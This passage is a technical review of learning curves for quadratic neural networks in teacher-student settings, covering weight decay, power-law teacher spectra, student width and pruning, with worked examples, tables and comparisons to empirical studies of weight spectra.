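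$$E=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\tilde\alpha\le\frac12\\[1mm]\frac29\,\tilde\alpha\,\big(4-\sqrt{6\tilde\alpha-2}\big)^2&\text{if }\frac12\le\tilde\alpha\le3\\[1mm]0&\text{if }\tilde\alpha\ge3\end{cases}$$

The wide student's error stays at 1 until $n=m^*d/2$ and reaches zero at $n=3m^*d$. The optimal student's error starts to fall at the same point but reaches zero at $n=m^*d$, where the wide student's error is still 0.89. At $n=2m^*d$ the wide student's error is 0.31.

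The factor of three comes from the term $6u^2$, which dominates the wide student's error when the noise is weak. The optimal student's error accounts for $2u^2$ of this and comes from noise that no method can remove. The remaining $4u^2=(2u)^2$ comes from lowering the teacher's eigenvalues by $2u$, in units of their size. With noisy labels and many examples, the wide student's error is $3\Delta/(2\tilde\alpha)$, also three times the optimum, so it falls at the optimal rate.

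Too much weight decay can also delay the start of learning. The relevant strength is $\bar\lambda=\lambda\sqrt{m/m^*}$, which grows with the student's width at fixed $\lambda$. If $\bar\lambda$ exceeds $4+2\Delta$, the student learns nothing about the teacher until $\tilde\alpha=(\bar\lambda-2-\Delta)/4$. For example, a student 100 times wider than the teacher with $\lambda=1$ has $\bar\lambda=10$, and on noiseless labels it needs two labels per weight, instead of half a label, before it learns anything.

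The approach to this limit is slow. At $\kappa^*=0.01$, the wide student needs 2.3 labels per weight to recover the teacher, and at $\kappa^*=0.2$ it needs 1.3. The factor of three is therefore the worst case among random teachers of extensive width, and for moderately wide teachers, weight decay comes much closer to the optimum.

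## Learning curves when the teacher's eigenvalues follow a power law

A teacher with random Gaussian weights has many directions of comparable strength. Defilippis and colleagues study a teacher with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Its feature matrix has randomly oriented eigenvectors and eigenvalues

$$\theta_i=\sqrt d\;i^{-\gamma},\qquad i=1,\dots,d,\qquad \gamma>\tfrac12$$

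The condition on $\gamma$ keeps the mean squared eigenvalue, $Q^*=\sum_i i^{-2\gamma}$, finite as $d$ grows. For $\gamma=1$, $Q^*$ is about 1.64, and the largest eigenvalue accounts for 61% of it and the ten largest for 94%. For the Gaussian teacher with 250 neurons in dimension 1000, the ten largest account for at most 16%.

The power-law assumption comes from kernel regression theory, which uses power laws to describe target functions, and from signal processing, which uses them to describe natural signals. The Fourier or wavelet coefficients of such signals are rarely exactly zero but decay roughly as a power law. A quadratic teacher has a power-law spectrum if, for example, its neurons are orthogonal and its readout weights decay as a power of their rank.

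A Gaussian teacher of extensive width becomes learnable at about $d^2$ examples. When the teacher's eigenvalues follow a power law, a student can find a single strong direction from about $d$ examples, because that direction has only $d$ unknown coordinates, and it finds weaker directions as the number of examples $n$ increases. The error therefore falls gradually over a wide range of $n$, and the theory predicts the exponent of this decline. As in the previous section, the student has at least $d$ neurons, $\tilde\lambda=\lambda\sqrt\kappa$ is its effective weight decay, and $E$ is half the mean squared error.

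### Features emerge from the noise one by one

The student learns the teacher's matrix plus noise of strength $s$, with every eigenvalue lowered by $\tau$ and negative results set to zero. The noise level is $s^2=(2E+\Delta)\,d^2/(4n)$. A feature, meaning one eigenvector of $S^*$ with its eigenvalue, becomes visible as an isolated eigenvalue, or outlier, when $\theta_i>s$. The number of features that pass this test is

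$$K=\left(\frac{4n}{(2E+\Delta)\,d}\right)^{1/(2\gamma)}\approx\left(\frac{4n}{\Delta d}\right)^{1/(2\gamma)}$$

where the approximation holds once the error is small compared with the label noise. For $\gamma=1$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the first feature emerges just before $n=d$. Doubling the number of features takes $2^{2\gamma}$ times as much data.

The features beyond $K$ contribute about $K^{1-2\gamma}/(2\gamma-1)$ to the error. With suitable weight decay, the errors in the visible features are of the same order, so

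$$E\sim K^{1-2\gamma}\sim\left(\frac nd\right)^{-1+1/(2\gamma)}$$

For $\gamma=1$, four times as much data halves the error. The exponent approaches $-1$ for steep spectra and 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1/2.

For $\gamma=1$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $n/d=100$, the approximate formula gives $K=\sqrt{800}\approx28$ outliers. If weight decay is just strong enough to remove the noise eigenvalues ($\tau=2s$), the error is $4/K\approx0.14$, compared with 1.64 for a student that has learned nothing. At this sample size the student's own error still adds noticeably to the noise. Including it lowers the number of outliers to 21 and raises the error to about 0.19.

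In dimension $d=800$ this example has 80,000 training labels, and the right weight decay is $\tilde\lambda\approx1.2$. The noise level is then $s\approx1.32$ and the cut is $\tau\approx2.64$:

| Rank of the feature | Teacher's eigenvalue | Learned eigenvalue | Squared cosine between learned and true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
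| 20 | 1.4 | 0.006 | 0.13 |

Ridge regression on the products $x_jx_k$ does far worse. Its error at this sample size is $(1-2\alpha)Q^*\approx1.2$ even with noiseless labels, because it spreads its estimate over all directions instead of concentrating on the strong ones.

Without label noise, the student's own error is the only source of noise, so every improvement makes the next feature easier to find. The number of outliers then grows in proportion to $n/d$, and the error falls as $(n/d)^{1-2\gamma}$, with the same exponent that Ben Arous and colleagues found for noiseless teachers. In the example with $\gamma=1$, the student would find about 50 features and have an error of 0.08.

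### Reading the error off the learned spectrum

Defilippis and colleagues split the error into learned noise, unlearned features and imprecision in the learned features. Let $\ell_i=\theta_i+s^2/\theta_i-\tau$ be the learned eigenvalue of feature $i$. When $\tau<2s$,

$$E\approx\underbrace{s^2\int_{\tau/s}^{2}\rho_{\text{sc}}(x)\Big(x-\frac\tau s\Big)^2dx}_{\text{learned noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1d\sum_{i>K}\theta_i^2}_{\text{unlearned features}}+\underbrace{\frac1d\sum_{i\le K}\Big[(\ell_i-\theta_i)^2+\frac{2s^2}{\theta_i}\,\ell_i\Big]}_{\text{imprecision}}$$

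where $\rho_{\text{sc}}$ is the semicircle density. (Defilippis and colleagues print the last term without the factor 2, but expanding the first line of their derivation produces it.) A further term, for features at the edge of the noise, is always smaller than the learned noise. When $\tau\ge2s$, the first term vanishes and $K$ counts the features with $\ell_i>0$.

Each term corresponds to a part of the spectrum:

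- **Learned noise** is the mean square of the small eigenvalues that form the continuous bulk. One can measure it directly in a trained network.
- **Unlearned features** are the teacher's eigenvalues that the bulk hides or the cut removes. They leave no visible trace, so estimating this term means extrapolating the power law from the outliers.
- **Imprecision** affects the outliers in two ways. The part $(\ell_i-\theta_i)^2$ measures how far the learned eigenvalue is from the true one, and $2s^2\ell_i/\theta_i$ is the cost of a tilted eigenvector.

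In the example, the unlearned features contribute about 0.05 to the error, tilted eigenvectors 0.03, and eigenvalues of the wrong size 0.11. Learned noise contributes nothing. Most of the error thus comes from lowering every eigenvalue by the same amount, including the strong ones that the data determine well.

The Bayes-optimal student avoids this cost. Applying its eigenvalue rule to the same teacher gives an error of $\frac{8\gamma^2}{4\gamma^2-1}K^{1-2\gamma}$, while the best weight decay gives $\frac{24\gamma^3}{(4\gamma^2-1)(\gamma+1)}K^{1-2\gamma}$. The exponents agree, and the ratio of the errors is

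$$\frac{3\gamma}{\gamma+1}$$

For $\gamma=1$, weight decay is therefore worse by a factor of 1.5 when $n/d$ is large. This factor approaches 1 as $\gamma$ approaches 1/2, and 3 for very steep spectra. The factor was also 3 for the very narrow teachers in the previous section.

### Too little weight decay

The weight decay that just removes the noise is

$$\tilde\lambda_c\approx4\sqrt{\Delta\alpha}=\frac{4\sqrt{\Delta n}}d$$

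Much weaker decay is harmless at first. A student with vanishing weight decay fits all $n$ labels, which requires it to let some noise eigenvalues through the cut. As long as $n$ is far below $d^2$, it needs only a thin slice of them from the edge of the semicircle. Their contribution to the error is

$$\frac\Delta7\left(\frac{15\pi\alpha}4\right)^{2/5}$$

The error from fitting noise grows with the number of examples, while the error from the features shrinks. The two are of the same order when $n\sim d^{(18\gamma-5)/(14\gamma-5)}$, an exponent between 9/7 and 2. Beyond this point, more data make the student worse, because it still learns new features but fits noise faster. For $\gamma=1$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $d=10^6$, both errors are about 0.02 at $n/d\approx4300$.

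The error peaks at $n=d^2/4$, the interpolation threshold for purely random labels, because a power-law teacher has so few eigenvalues above the noise that they hardly affect the parameter count. The height of the peak scales as $\tilde\lambda^{-2/3}$, so reducing the weight decay $\tilde\lambda$ by a factor of 1000 makes the peak 100 times higher.

For $n\gg d^2$ the error falls again. Half of the noise eigenvalues are negative and disappear, which leaves $E\approx s^2/2\approx\Delta d^2/(8n)$. This $d^2/n$ decay is the usual rate for fitting about $d^2$ parameters, but it is not optimal until $n$ reaches about $d^{2\gamma+1}$, when even the weakest feature rises above the noise. With $\gamma=1$, $\Delta=0.5$, $d=10^4$ and $n=10^8$, a student with almost no weight decay has an error of about 0.08 from learned noise alone, while a student with the best weight decay has a total error of about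 0.014.

The weight decay $\tilde\lambda$ does not have to equal $\tilde\lambda_c$ exactly, because the learned noise grows only as $(1-\tilde\lambda/\tilde\lambda_c)^{7/2}$ just below the critical value. When $n\gg d^2$, even half the critical weight decay removes about 90% of this noise.

### Too much weight decay

Above $\tilde\lambda_c$ the cut is $\tau\approx\tilde\lambda d^2/(4n)$, which exceeds the edge of the noise, so it removes real features. Once the cut exceeds the largest eigenvalue, $\sqrt d$, the student learns nothing. In the example with $d=800$ and 80,000 labels, this happens at $\tilde\lambda\approx14$. At $\tilde\lambda=4$ the cut is 8, only three outliers remain, and the error is about 0.5 instead of 0.19.

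As $n$ increases at fixed $\tilde\lambda$, the number of outliers grows as $(4n/(\tilde\lambda d^{3/2}))^{1/\gamma}$ and the error is

$$E\approx\frac{2\gamma}{2\gamma-1}\left(\frac{4n}{\tilde\lambda d^{3/2}}\right)^{-2+1/\gamma}$$

This exponent is twice that of the optimal rate. Strong weight decay is still no better, because its curve starts much higher. The critical value $\tilde\lambda_c$ grows with $n$, and the two curves meet when it reaches the student's weight decay. A learning curve at fixed weight decay can fall faster than the optimal curve for a while, so its slope alone is not enough to judge how well the student uses its data.

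If $n$ exceeds about $\tilde\lambda d^{\gamma+3/2}$ while $\tilde\lambda$ is still above $\tilde\lambda_c$, all the teacher's eigenvalues survive, but each is estimated too low by $\tau$. The error is then $E\approx\tau^2=\tilde\lambda^2d^4/(16n^2)$.

The following table collects the rates for noisy labels, leaving out constant factors. Here $n_\times=d^{(18\gamma-5)/(14\gamma-5)}$.

| Weight decay | Number of examples | Error | Learned eigenvalues |
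|---|---|---|---|
| below $\tilde\lambda_c$ | $n\ll d$ | no improvement | nearly all zero |
| below $\tilde\lambda_c$ | $d\ll n\ll n_\times$ | $(d/n)^{1-1/(2\gamma)}$ | outliers and a thin bulk |
| below $\tilde\lambda_c$ | $n_\times\ll n\ll d^2$ | $(n/d^2)^{2/5}$ | more outliers, bulk carries more weight |
| below $\tilde\lambda_c$ | $n=d^2/4$ | $\tilde\lambda^{-2/3}$ | wide bulk dominates |
| below $\tilde\lambda_c$ | $d^2\ll n\ll d^{2\gamma+1}$ | $d^2/n$ | shrinking bulk, outliers merge into its edge |
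| below $\tilde\lambda_c$ | $n\gg d^{2\gamma+1}$ | $d^2/n$ | the teacher's power law |
| above $\tilde\lambda_c$ | $n\ll\tilde\lambda d^{3/2}$ | no improvement | all zero |
| above $\tilde\lambda_c$ | $\tilde\lambda d^{3/2}\ll n\ll\tilde\lambda d^{\gamma+3/2}$ | $(\tilde\lambda d^{3/2}/n)^{2-1/\gamma}$ | outliers and zeros |
| above $\tilde\lambda_c$ | $n\gg\tilde\lambda d^{\gamma+3/2}$ | $(\tilde\lambda d^2/n)^2$ | the teacher's power law, shifted down |

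With weight decay of order $\tilde\lambda_c$, the student attains the Bayes-optimal rate throughout, which is $(d/n)^{1-1/(2\gamma)}$ from $n\sim d$ up to $n\sim d^{2\gamma+1}$ and $d^2/n$ for larger $n$. Tuning the weight decay therefore removes both the rise and the peak. Weaker decay also attains the optimal rate when $n$ is below $n_\times$ or above $d^{2\gamma+1}$.

### How well the equations hold outside their proven range

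The theorem of Erba and colleagues assumes that $n/d^2$ and $\lambda$ stay fixed as $d$ grows, but here $n$ may be as small as $d$ and $\lambda$ may depend on $d$. The largest eigenvalues of power-law teachers also grow as $\sqrt d$, which is the difficulty mentioned earlier. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that the equations still give the error up to a vanishing relative correction. There is a precedent in ridge regression, where theorists used similar formulas outside their proven range for years before others proved non-asymptotic versions.

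To test the conjecture, they trained networks in dimensions 100, 200, 400 and 800 with $\Delta=0.5$ and weight decay $1/d$, 1 and $\sqrt d$, using LBFGS. The measured errors followed the equations closely across the phases, and the slopes agreed with the predicted rates. In dimensions 400 and 800, histograms of the learned eigenvalues also agreed with the predicted bulk and outliers.

These tests support the equations more strongly than they support the individual exponents. Defilippis and colleagues first solved the equations with an approximation that neglected the outliers in some derivatives, but the results did not match the simulations. They then evaluated the equations by sampling random matrices of the same size as the network. Deriving the rates requires further approximations, such as treating all but a vanishing fraction of the teacher's eigenvalues as zero and lifting this restriction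 at the end. Some regimes are also too narrow to measure at this size. For $\gamma=1$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $d=800$, the leading-order formulas put the start of the rise at $n/d\approx180$ and the peak at 200, which leaves almost no range over which to observe the exponent 2/5.

Defilippis and colleagues find the same phases, with $n$ in place of $n/d$, for the linear network whose training with weight decay is equivalent to the LASSO. Only the overfitting term differs. Gaussian noise on individual coefficients has no sharp edge, so no cutoff removes it completely, and the term falls off only as $1/\log(d/n)$ when $n\ll d$. The tuned rate agrees, up to logarithms, with the best rate statisticians had already proved for sparse regression, which provides a separate check.

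### Comparison with the weights of trained networks

The feature matrix of a quadratic network is $W^\top W$ up to a constant. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the eigenvalues of the same kind of matrix for individual layers of real networks. In small or old networks such as LeNet5, they found a random bulk with a few outliers. In larger image classifiers such as AlexNet and Inception, the eigenvalues had a heavy tail, with no scale that separated signal from noise. From these results, Mahoney and Martin (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, speculated that the weight matrices of all large, well-optimised networks have heavy-tailed spectra. Martin and Mahoney also arranged the shapes of the spectra into a sequence of phases, and Defilippis and colleagues borrowed several of the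 phases' names.

The resemblance is close. In the quadratic network, a bulk with outliers appears at moderate $n$, and heavy tails appear when nearly all features rise above the noise. Martin and Mahoney also used extreme weight penalties to produce a "rank collapse", in which one or a few eigenvalues dominate and the rest nearly vanish. Strong weight decay has a similar effect on the quadratic student. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, stress that trained weight matrices have heavy-tailed spectra although their individual entries are not heavy-tailed, which puzzled earlier theorists. A power-law teacher reproduces this too, because each large eigenvalue belongs to a randomly oriented eigenvector, which spreads it over all $d^2$ entries, so no single entry is large.

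For the quadratic network, the equations give both the learned spectrum and the test error. The empirical work lacked a known spectrum to compare with. Martin and Hinrichs (2025) concede in *SETOL* that there is no ground truth for the limiting spectrum of strongly correlated weights, and they use random matrices with heavy-tailed entries as a guide.

However, the heavy tail in this model is an assumption. The inputs are independent Gaussians and the loss does not push the spectrum toward a power law, so the tail can only come from the teacher. A student that learns a Gaussian teacher perfectly has a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum, which has no heavy tail. The theory supports the claim that a better student's spectrum is closer to its teacher's, so its explanation of why heavy tails accompany low error applies only to tasks with a power-law structure. Hodgkinson and colleagues list other possible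 origins, including power-law correlations in the input data and random multiplicative fluctuations during training, but the quadratic model contains neither.

The analysis of quadratic networks also has no counterpart to Martin and Mahoney's best-known experiment, in which they trained a small version of AlexNet on the same images with batch sizes from 500 down to 2. As the batch size shrank, the spectra of the fully connected layers changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy rose. The global minimum of a quadratic network's loss depends on the data and the weight decay, not on the batch size.

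The bulk may have a different origin too. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and also examined larger pretrained networks. Most singular values and their vectors were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and only the largest showed signs of learning. They attribute the random part to the initial weights, which training leaves largely unchanged. In the quadratic theory, the student's final matrix does not depend on its initial weights, and the bulk comes from label noise and limited data. Adding training data and corrupting labels could distinguish these explanations, since each should change the bulk in the theory but have little effect on a bulk left over from initialisation.

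Thamm and colleagues also dispute the power laws. They applied the Hill estimator, which measures the local slope of a distribution's tail, and found no constant slope in most of the networks. Such a result would not rule out a power-law target. In the worked example, the teacher's eigenvalues fall exactly as $1/i$, but the learned ones fall with an average exponent of about 1.2 between ranks 1 and 3 and about 1.8 between ranks 3 and 10, because weight decay subtracts the same amount from each. Even a good power-law fit to trained weights therefore does not reliably estimate $\gamma$ unless the amount subtracted is small compared with the eigenvalues in the fit.

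*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether spectra predict quality without reference to a teacher. It uses Bayesian statistics to derive a score that needs only the eigenvalues of the last layer, and lower scores should mean better models. The score's rank correlation with accuracy was $-0.71$ across image classifiers trained on ImageNet, $-0.66$ for the Pythia language models and $-0.77$ for Qwen3.5. The last two correlations are not statistically significant, because each family included only six models. The score showed no correlation with accuracy for vision transformers or for models that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) before the last layer.

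In Wilson and colleagues' analysis of a family of heavy-tailed spectra, the score has its best value at an intermediate heaviness. For a ResNet50 image classifier, the test error during training was lowest near that value. But they set one constant in the score using the epoch with the lowest test error, so for this network they could not have used the score to decide when to stop training.

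## How the student's own width changes what it learns

So far the student has had at least as many neurons as the input has dimensions, in which case its width only rescales the weight decay. A narrower student with $m$ neurons can learn a feature matrix of rank at most $m$. This limit can hurt learning by excluding features or help by excluding noise.

### Three meanings of "overparameterised"

A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs. Papers on teacher-student models measure this by comparing the student's width with three different quantities:

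- **The teacher's width $m^*$.** *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) defines the overparameterisation ratio as $m/m^*$. As *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) puts it, a student as wide as the teacher can represent exactly the same functions, and a wider one can represent more. With a quadratic activation, this gain stops at $m=d$.
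- **The input dimension $d$.** When $m\ge d$, the student can represent every feature matrix without negative eigenvalues, and its training loss has no local minimum that is not global.
- **The number of examples $n$.** The student is overparameterised in this sense if it can fit all the training labels exactly. People often check this by comparing the number of weights, $md$, with $n$.

These comparisons can give different results. Suppose $d=1000$, the teacher has 10 neurons, the student has 100, and there are 120,000 examples. The student is overparameterised relative to the teacher but not relative to the input. It has 100,000 weights, fewer than the number of examples, yet it can fit random labels on about 134,000 examples, for a reason explained below.

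Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, used the first comparison. They kept both widths fixed while $d$ grew, and trained with one-pass gradient descent on noisy labels. When they trained only the first layer of a network with a sigmoidal activation, half the mean squared error ended up at

$$\frac{\eta\,\Delta}{2\pi}\left(m-m^*+\frac{m^*}{\sqrt3}\right)$$

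for a small learning rate $\eta$. Each superfluous neuron thus adds the same amount of error, because it has no teacher neuron to match and only picks up label noise. With a teacher of 4 neurons, a student of 8 ends up with 2.7 times the error of a student of 4. Weight decay did not help in their experiments.

When both layers were trained, several sigmoidal student neurons specialised to the same teacher neuron and shared its readout weight. The student therefore averaged several noisy estimates, and its error fell as it grew wider. With ReLU and linear activations, the error stayed the same at every width. The effect of extra width depended on the activation and on which layers were trained, even with the same algorithm.

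The error in this formula is proportional to the learning rate because each new example keeps disturbing the weights. The error at the global minimum of a training loss has no such term, so empirical risk minimisation needs a separate analysis of width.

### A limit on rank

Girardin and colleagues answer it for the quadratic network and the power-law teacher of the previous section, whose eigenvalues are $\theta_i=\sqrt d\,i^{-\gamma}$ up to a constant factor. Their formula for the learned matrix is

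$$\hat S=\big(S^*+s\,\xi-\tau I\big)_+^{(m)}$$

Only the superscript is new, and it means that the student keeps the $m$ largest eigenvalues and sets the rest to zero. The noise level still satisfies $s^2=(2E+\Delta)\,d^2/(4n)$, where $E$ is half the mean squared error.

If the student is narrow and has plenty of data, it learns the teacher's $m$ strongest features almost perfectly. Its error then comes from the features it has no room for:

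$$E\approx\sum_{i>m}i^{-2\gamma}\approx\frac{m^{1-2\gamma}}{2\gamma-1}$$

No matrix of rank $m$ can have a lower error, so more data does not reduce it. For $\gamma=1.25$, doubling the width divides this error by 2.8.

Widening the student helps as long as the next feature is distinguishable from the noise. The number of distinguishable features is the effective width, $K\sim(n/d)^{1/(2\gamma)}$.

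### What happens when the student is wider than it needs to be

Suppose the weight decay is weak, meaning that $\tilde\lambda$ is far below $\sqrt n/d$, and $n$ lies between $d$ and $d^2$. A student wider than $K$ fills its spare rank with the largest eigenvalues of the noise, which lie close to $2s$. If there are about $m$ of them and $m\ll d$, they contribute $4s^2m/d$ to the error. Inserting the formula for $s^2$ gives $E=(2E+\Delta)\,md/n$, and therefore

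$$E\approx\frac{\Delta\,md}{n-2md}$$

The error first grows in proportion to the width, as $\Delta\,md/n$, and then diverges at $m=n/(2d)$. The cause is the same feedback as in double descent.

At the divergence, the student can fit every training label. This happens before $m=n/d$, where the number of weights equals the number of labels, because training also selects which $m$ directions to keep, and it selects those that fit the noise best. In the pair count used for the wide student, a kept eigenvalue $x=2s$ and a discarded eigenvalue $y$ count as $x/(x-y)$ parameters, which exceeds 1 when $y$ is positive and averages 2 over the semicircle. Each kept noise direction therefore uses up $2d$ labels instead of $d$. *Computing the degrees of freedom of rank-regularized estimators and cousins* (2019) shows the same effect in matrix denoising, where the best approximation of a given rank typically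 has more degrees of freedom than free parameters.

Beyond this width, the student has more rank than it needs to fit the labels. Weight decay, however weak, then selects the fit with the smallest trace. The spurious eigenvalues shrink to about $ns/(md)$ each, so their sum stays at $ns/d$ while the sum of their squares falls as $1/m$. The error they cause is

$$E\approx\frac{\Delta\,n}{4md-2n}$$

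This decline ends once the student's rank exceeds the rank a full-width student would use, and adding more neurons then has no effect.

Girardin and colleagues express these results as exponents, with $n$, $m$ and $E$ all written as powers of $d$. In terms of the quantities themselves, and without constant factors, their phases are:

| Student width | Error | Main source of the error |
|---|---|---|
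| $m\ll K$ | $m^{1-2\gamma}$ | features the student has no room for |
| $K\ll m\ll n/d$ | $md/n$ | noise eigenvalues in the spare rank |
| $m=n/(2d)$ | $\tilde\lambda^{-2/3}(m/d)^{1/3}$ | noise, amplified at the interpolation peak |
| $n/d\ll m\ll m_{\text{plateau}}$ | $n/(md)$ | noise spread over more and more directions |
| $m\gg m_{\text{plateau}}$ | same as at full width | noise and weak features |

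Here $m_{\text{plateau}}$ is about $(n/d)^{2-1/(2\gamma)}$ as long as a weakly penalised wide student gains more from extra data than it loses to overfitting. After that, $m_{\text{plateau}}$ is about $n^{3/5}d^{-1/5}$.

With more than about $d^2$ examples, a student narrower than the input can no longer fit the labels, so the error has no peak or second decline as width grows. With more than $d^{2\gamma+1}$ examples, even the weakest feature is detectable, and every neuron up to $m=d$ helps. The error drops abruptly near $m=d$, from order $d^{1-2\gamma}$ to order $d^2/n$, once the student has enough neurons to represent all the features.

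Strong weight decay or noiseless labels can each remove the overfitting. Strong weight decay sets the noise eigenvalues to zero, so the error falls as $m^{1-2\gamma}$ until the student is wide enough to represent all the features that survive the decay, and then stays flat. With noiseless labels and weak weight decay, the error falls as $m^{1-2\gamma}$ up to $m\sim n/d$ and stays at $(d/n)^{2\gamma-1}$ for wider students.

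### A worked case

Girardin and colleagues ran simulations with $d=400$ and $\gamma=1.25$. With $n=40{,}000$ examples, $n/d=100$, so up to constants the best width is $100^{0.4}\approx6$ and interpolation begins at a width near 100.

The first estimate remains accurate when the constants are included. Without weight decay, a feature that the student keeps adds $(2s^2+3s^4/\theta_i^2)/d$ to the error, and a feature that it drops adds $\theta_i^2/d$. Keeping a feature therefore gives a lower error if $\theta_i>\sqrt3\,s$. Matan Gavish and David Donoho found the same cutoff in 2014 for denoising a matrix by discarding its small singular values. For $\Delta=0.5$, eight features exceed the cutoff, so the best width is 8.

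The second estimate is rougher because its formula, $m=n/(2d)$, assumes that $m$ is much smaller than $d$. It gives 50 instead of 100, but when $d=400$, the 50 largest noise eigenvalues already reach well into the semicircle, and those deep inside it are less useful for fitting labels than those at its edge. According to the interpolation formula in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, a student can fit about 25,000 random labels with 50 neurons, about 36,000 with 100, and about 40,000 with 200 or more. The teacher's features raise these numbers somewhat. Interpolation therefore starts at a width between 100 and 200, which leaves almost no room for the second decline.

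All the phases appear when the dimension is larger. The errors below come from solving the equations approximately for $d=10{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, which keeps $n/d=100$, with $\gamma=1.25$, $\Delta=0.5$ and a very weak decay of $\tilde\lambda=0.001$. A student that has learned nothing has an error of 1.34.

| Student width $m$ | Error $E$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.055 |
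| 20 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.33 |
| 50 | about 4 |
| 100 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.18 |
| 600 or more | 0.12 |

A student with one neuron already removes about three quarters of the initial error, because the teacher's first feature is so strong. Widening the student from 8 neurons to 50 makes it worse than a student that has learned nothing. Error falls again when the student is very wide, but in this case the second descent only reaches twice the error of the student with 8 neurons.

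### Width, weight decay and pruning

Three methods keep the noise out of the learned matrix: choosing the right width, choosing the right weight decay, or training a wide student and then pruning it by keeping only the largest eigenvalues of its feature matrix. Girardin and colleagues find that each method reaches the Bayes-optimal rate, $(d/n)^{1-1/(2\gamma)}$ for $n$ between $d$ and $d^{2\gamma+1}$, under the following conditions.

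- **Weight decay** must have the critical strength $\tilde\lambda\sim\sqrt n/d$, and the student must be at least as wide as the effective width $K$. For a narrower student, no weight decay can make up for the missing rank. In terms of the original penalty, the right strength is $\lambda\sim\sqrt{n/(md)}$, so a wider student needs a smaller $\lambda$.
- **Width** must be close to $K$, and the weight decay must not exceed the critical strength. If it does, it removes real features, which no choice of width can bring back.
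- **Pruning** must also leave about $K$ eigenvalues, and it only helps if the wide student has overfitted, which requires weak weight decay and $n$ between $d$ and $d^{2\gamma+1}$.

Pruning works across a fairly wide range of final widths. Girardin and colleagues analyse a version that also lowers the surviving eigenvalues, leaving the smallest near zero. This version keeps the optimal rate up to a final width of about $d^{4/7}(n/d)^{3/(14\gamma)}$. (They print $d^{10/7}$, but their own error formula gives $d^{4/7}$.) In the example with $d=10{,}000$, the range is from about 6 to about 400, up to constants.

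Tuning the width or the weight decay usually takes several training runs, while pruning takes a single run at full width, where the training problem is convex.

Equal rates do not mean equal errors. For the same million examples, the approximate errors are:

| Method | Error $E$ |
|---|---|
| Wide student, very weak weight decay | 0.12 |
| Wide student, weight decay just strong enough to remove the noise | 0.08 |
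| Wide student pruned to its 12 outliers | 0.07 |
| Student with 8 neurons, very weak weight decay | 0.055 |
| Bayes-optimal student | 0.05 |

The narrow student does better than the tuned wide one because its limit on rank drops weak directions without lowering the strong ones. Applying the rule $\theta_i>\sqrt3\,s$ to a general power law, the error of the best width exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by the factor

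$$3^{-1/(2\gamma)}\,\frac{\gamma+1}{\gamma}$$

when $n/d$ is large and $n$ is still well below $d^{2\gamma+1}$. This factor is never more than 1.16, whereas the corresponding factor for weight decay, $3\gamma/(\gamma+1)$, is 1.67 for $\gamma=1.25$. This comparison assumes that training finds the global minimum, which is less certain for a narrow student than for a wide one.

The best width can also change abruptly. When $n$ is small enough that a wide student does not yet overfit, the dip near $K$ and the plateau have the same rate, so which is lower depends only on the constants. With $d=400$ and $\gamma=0.6$, Girardin and colleagues found that the best width jumped from the dip to the start of the plateau as they reduced the label noise. They could not calculate the constants precisely enough to tell whether this also happens in very large dimensions.

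### How far to trust the formula

Erba and colleagues' proof for $m\ge d$ relies on the training problem being convex. The problem is not convex when $m<d$, so Girardin and colleagues use the simplest form of the replica method. In doing so, they assume that the algorithm behind the equations still tracks the global minimum when it keeps only $m$ eigenvalues. They also use the equations far from $n\sim d^2$, as Defilippis and colleagues did.

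The first assumption can hold only if a stability condition does, though the condition does not guarantee it. If the last eigenvalue kept under the rank limit is an outlier, the condition holds for every $\gamma>1/2$. If that eigenvalue lies inside the noise bulk, it is almost equal to the first discarded one, and a tiny change in the data can swap them. The condition then holds only if $n$ is much larger than $d^2\log d$. The theory is thus better supported for students up to the effective width, including the best one, than for the overfitting phase and the peak. Girardin and colleagues add that the condition may lose its usual meaning outside the regime $n\sim d^2$.

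Girardin and colleagues trained networks with LBFGS in dimensions 400 and 800, with students as narrow as one neuron. In all these phases, the test errors lay very close to the predicted curves, including at the peak, which grew as they weakened the weight decay. In the regime $n\sim d^2$, the equations also agree with an independent derivation from the dynamics of gradient flow. These comparisons show that the formula describes what training finds, but they do not prove that training finds the global minimum, since an optimiser is not guaranteed to do so on a non-convex loss.

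With unlimited data the difficulty disappears, both for the squared error and for the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* (Shah, 2026) studies the same kind of quadratic student with yes/no labels, where the teacher's output sets the probability of a "yes" and the loss is the cross-entropy. If the labels are noisy, every local minimum of the expected loss is global, even when the student is narrower than the teacher. The rank limit alone therefore creates no bad local minima, and any that exist come from the finite training set.

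Shah also finds that the benefit of width depends on the noise in the labels. With noisy labels, the excess loss of the best student of width $m$ falls as $m^{1-2\gamma}$, the same rate as for the squared error. If the label is simply the sign of the teacher's output, the excess loss falls only as $m^{1/2-\gamma}$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical size of the part of the teacher's output that the student cannot represent. With noisy labels, this part shifts the probability of a "yes" by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, which adds about $\varepsilon^2$ to the loss. With deterministic labels, it matters only when the rest of the output is within about $\varepsilon$ of zero. This happens with probability of order $\varepsilon$, and the student is then close to guessing, so the excess loss is of order $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma=1.25$, doubling the width divides the excess loss by 2.8 with noisy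 labels and by 1.7 with deterministic ones.

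## Whether gradient training reaches the predicted solutions

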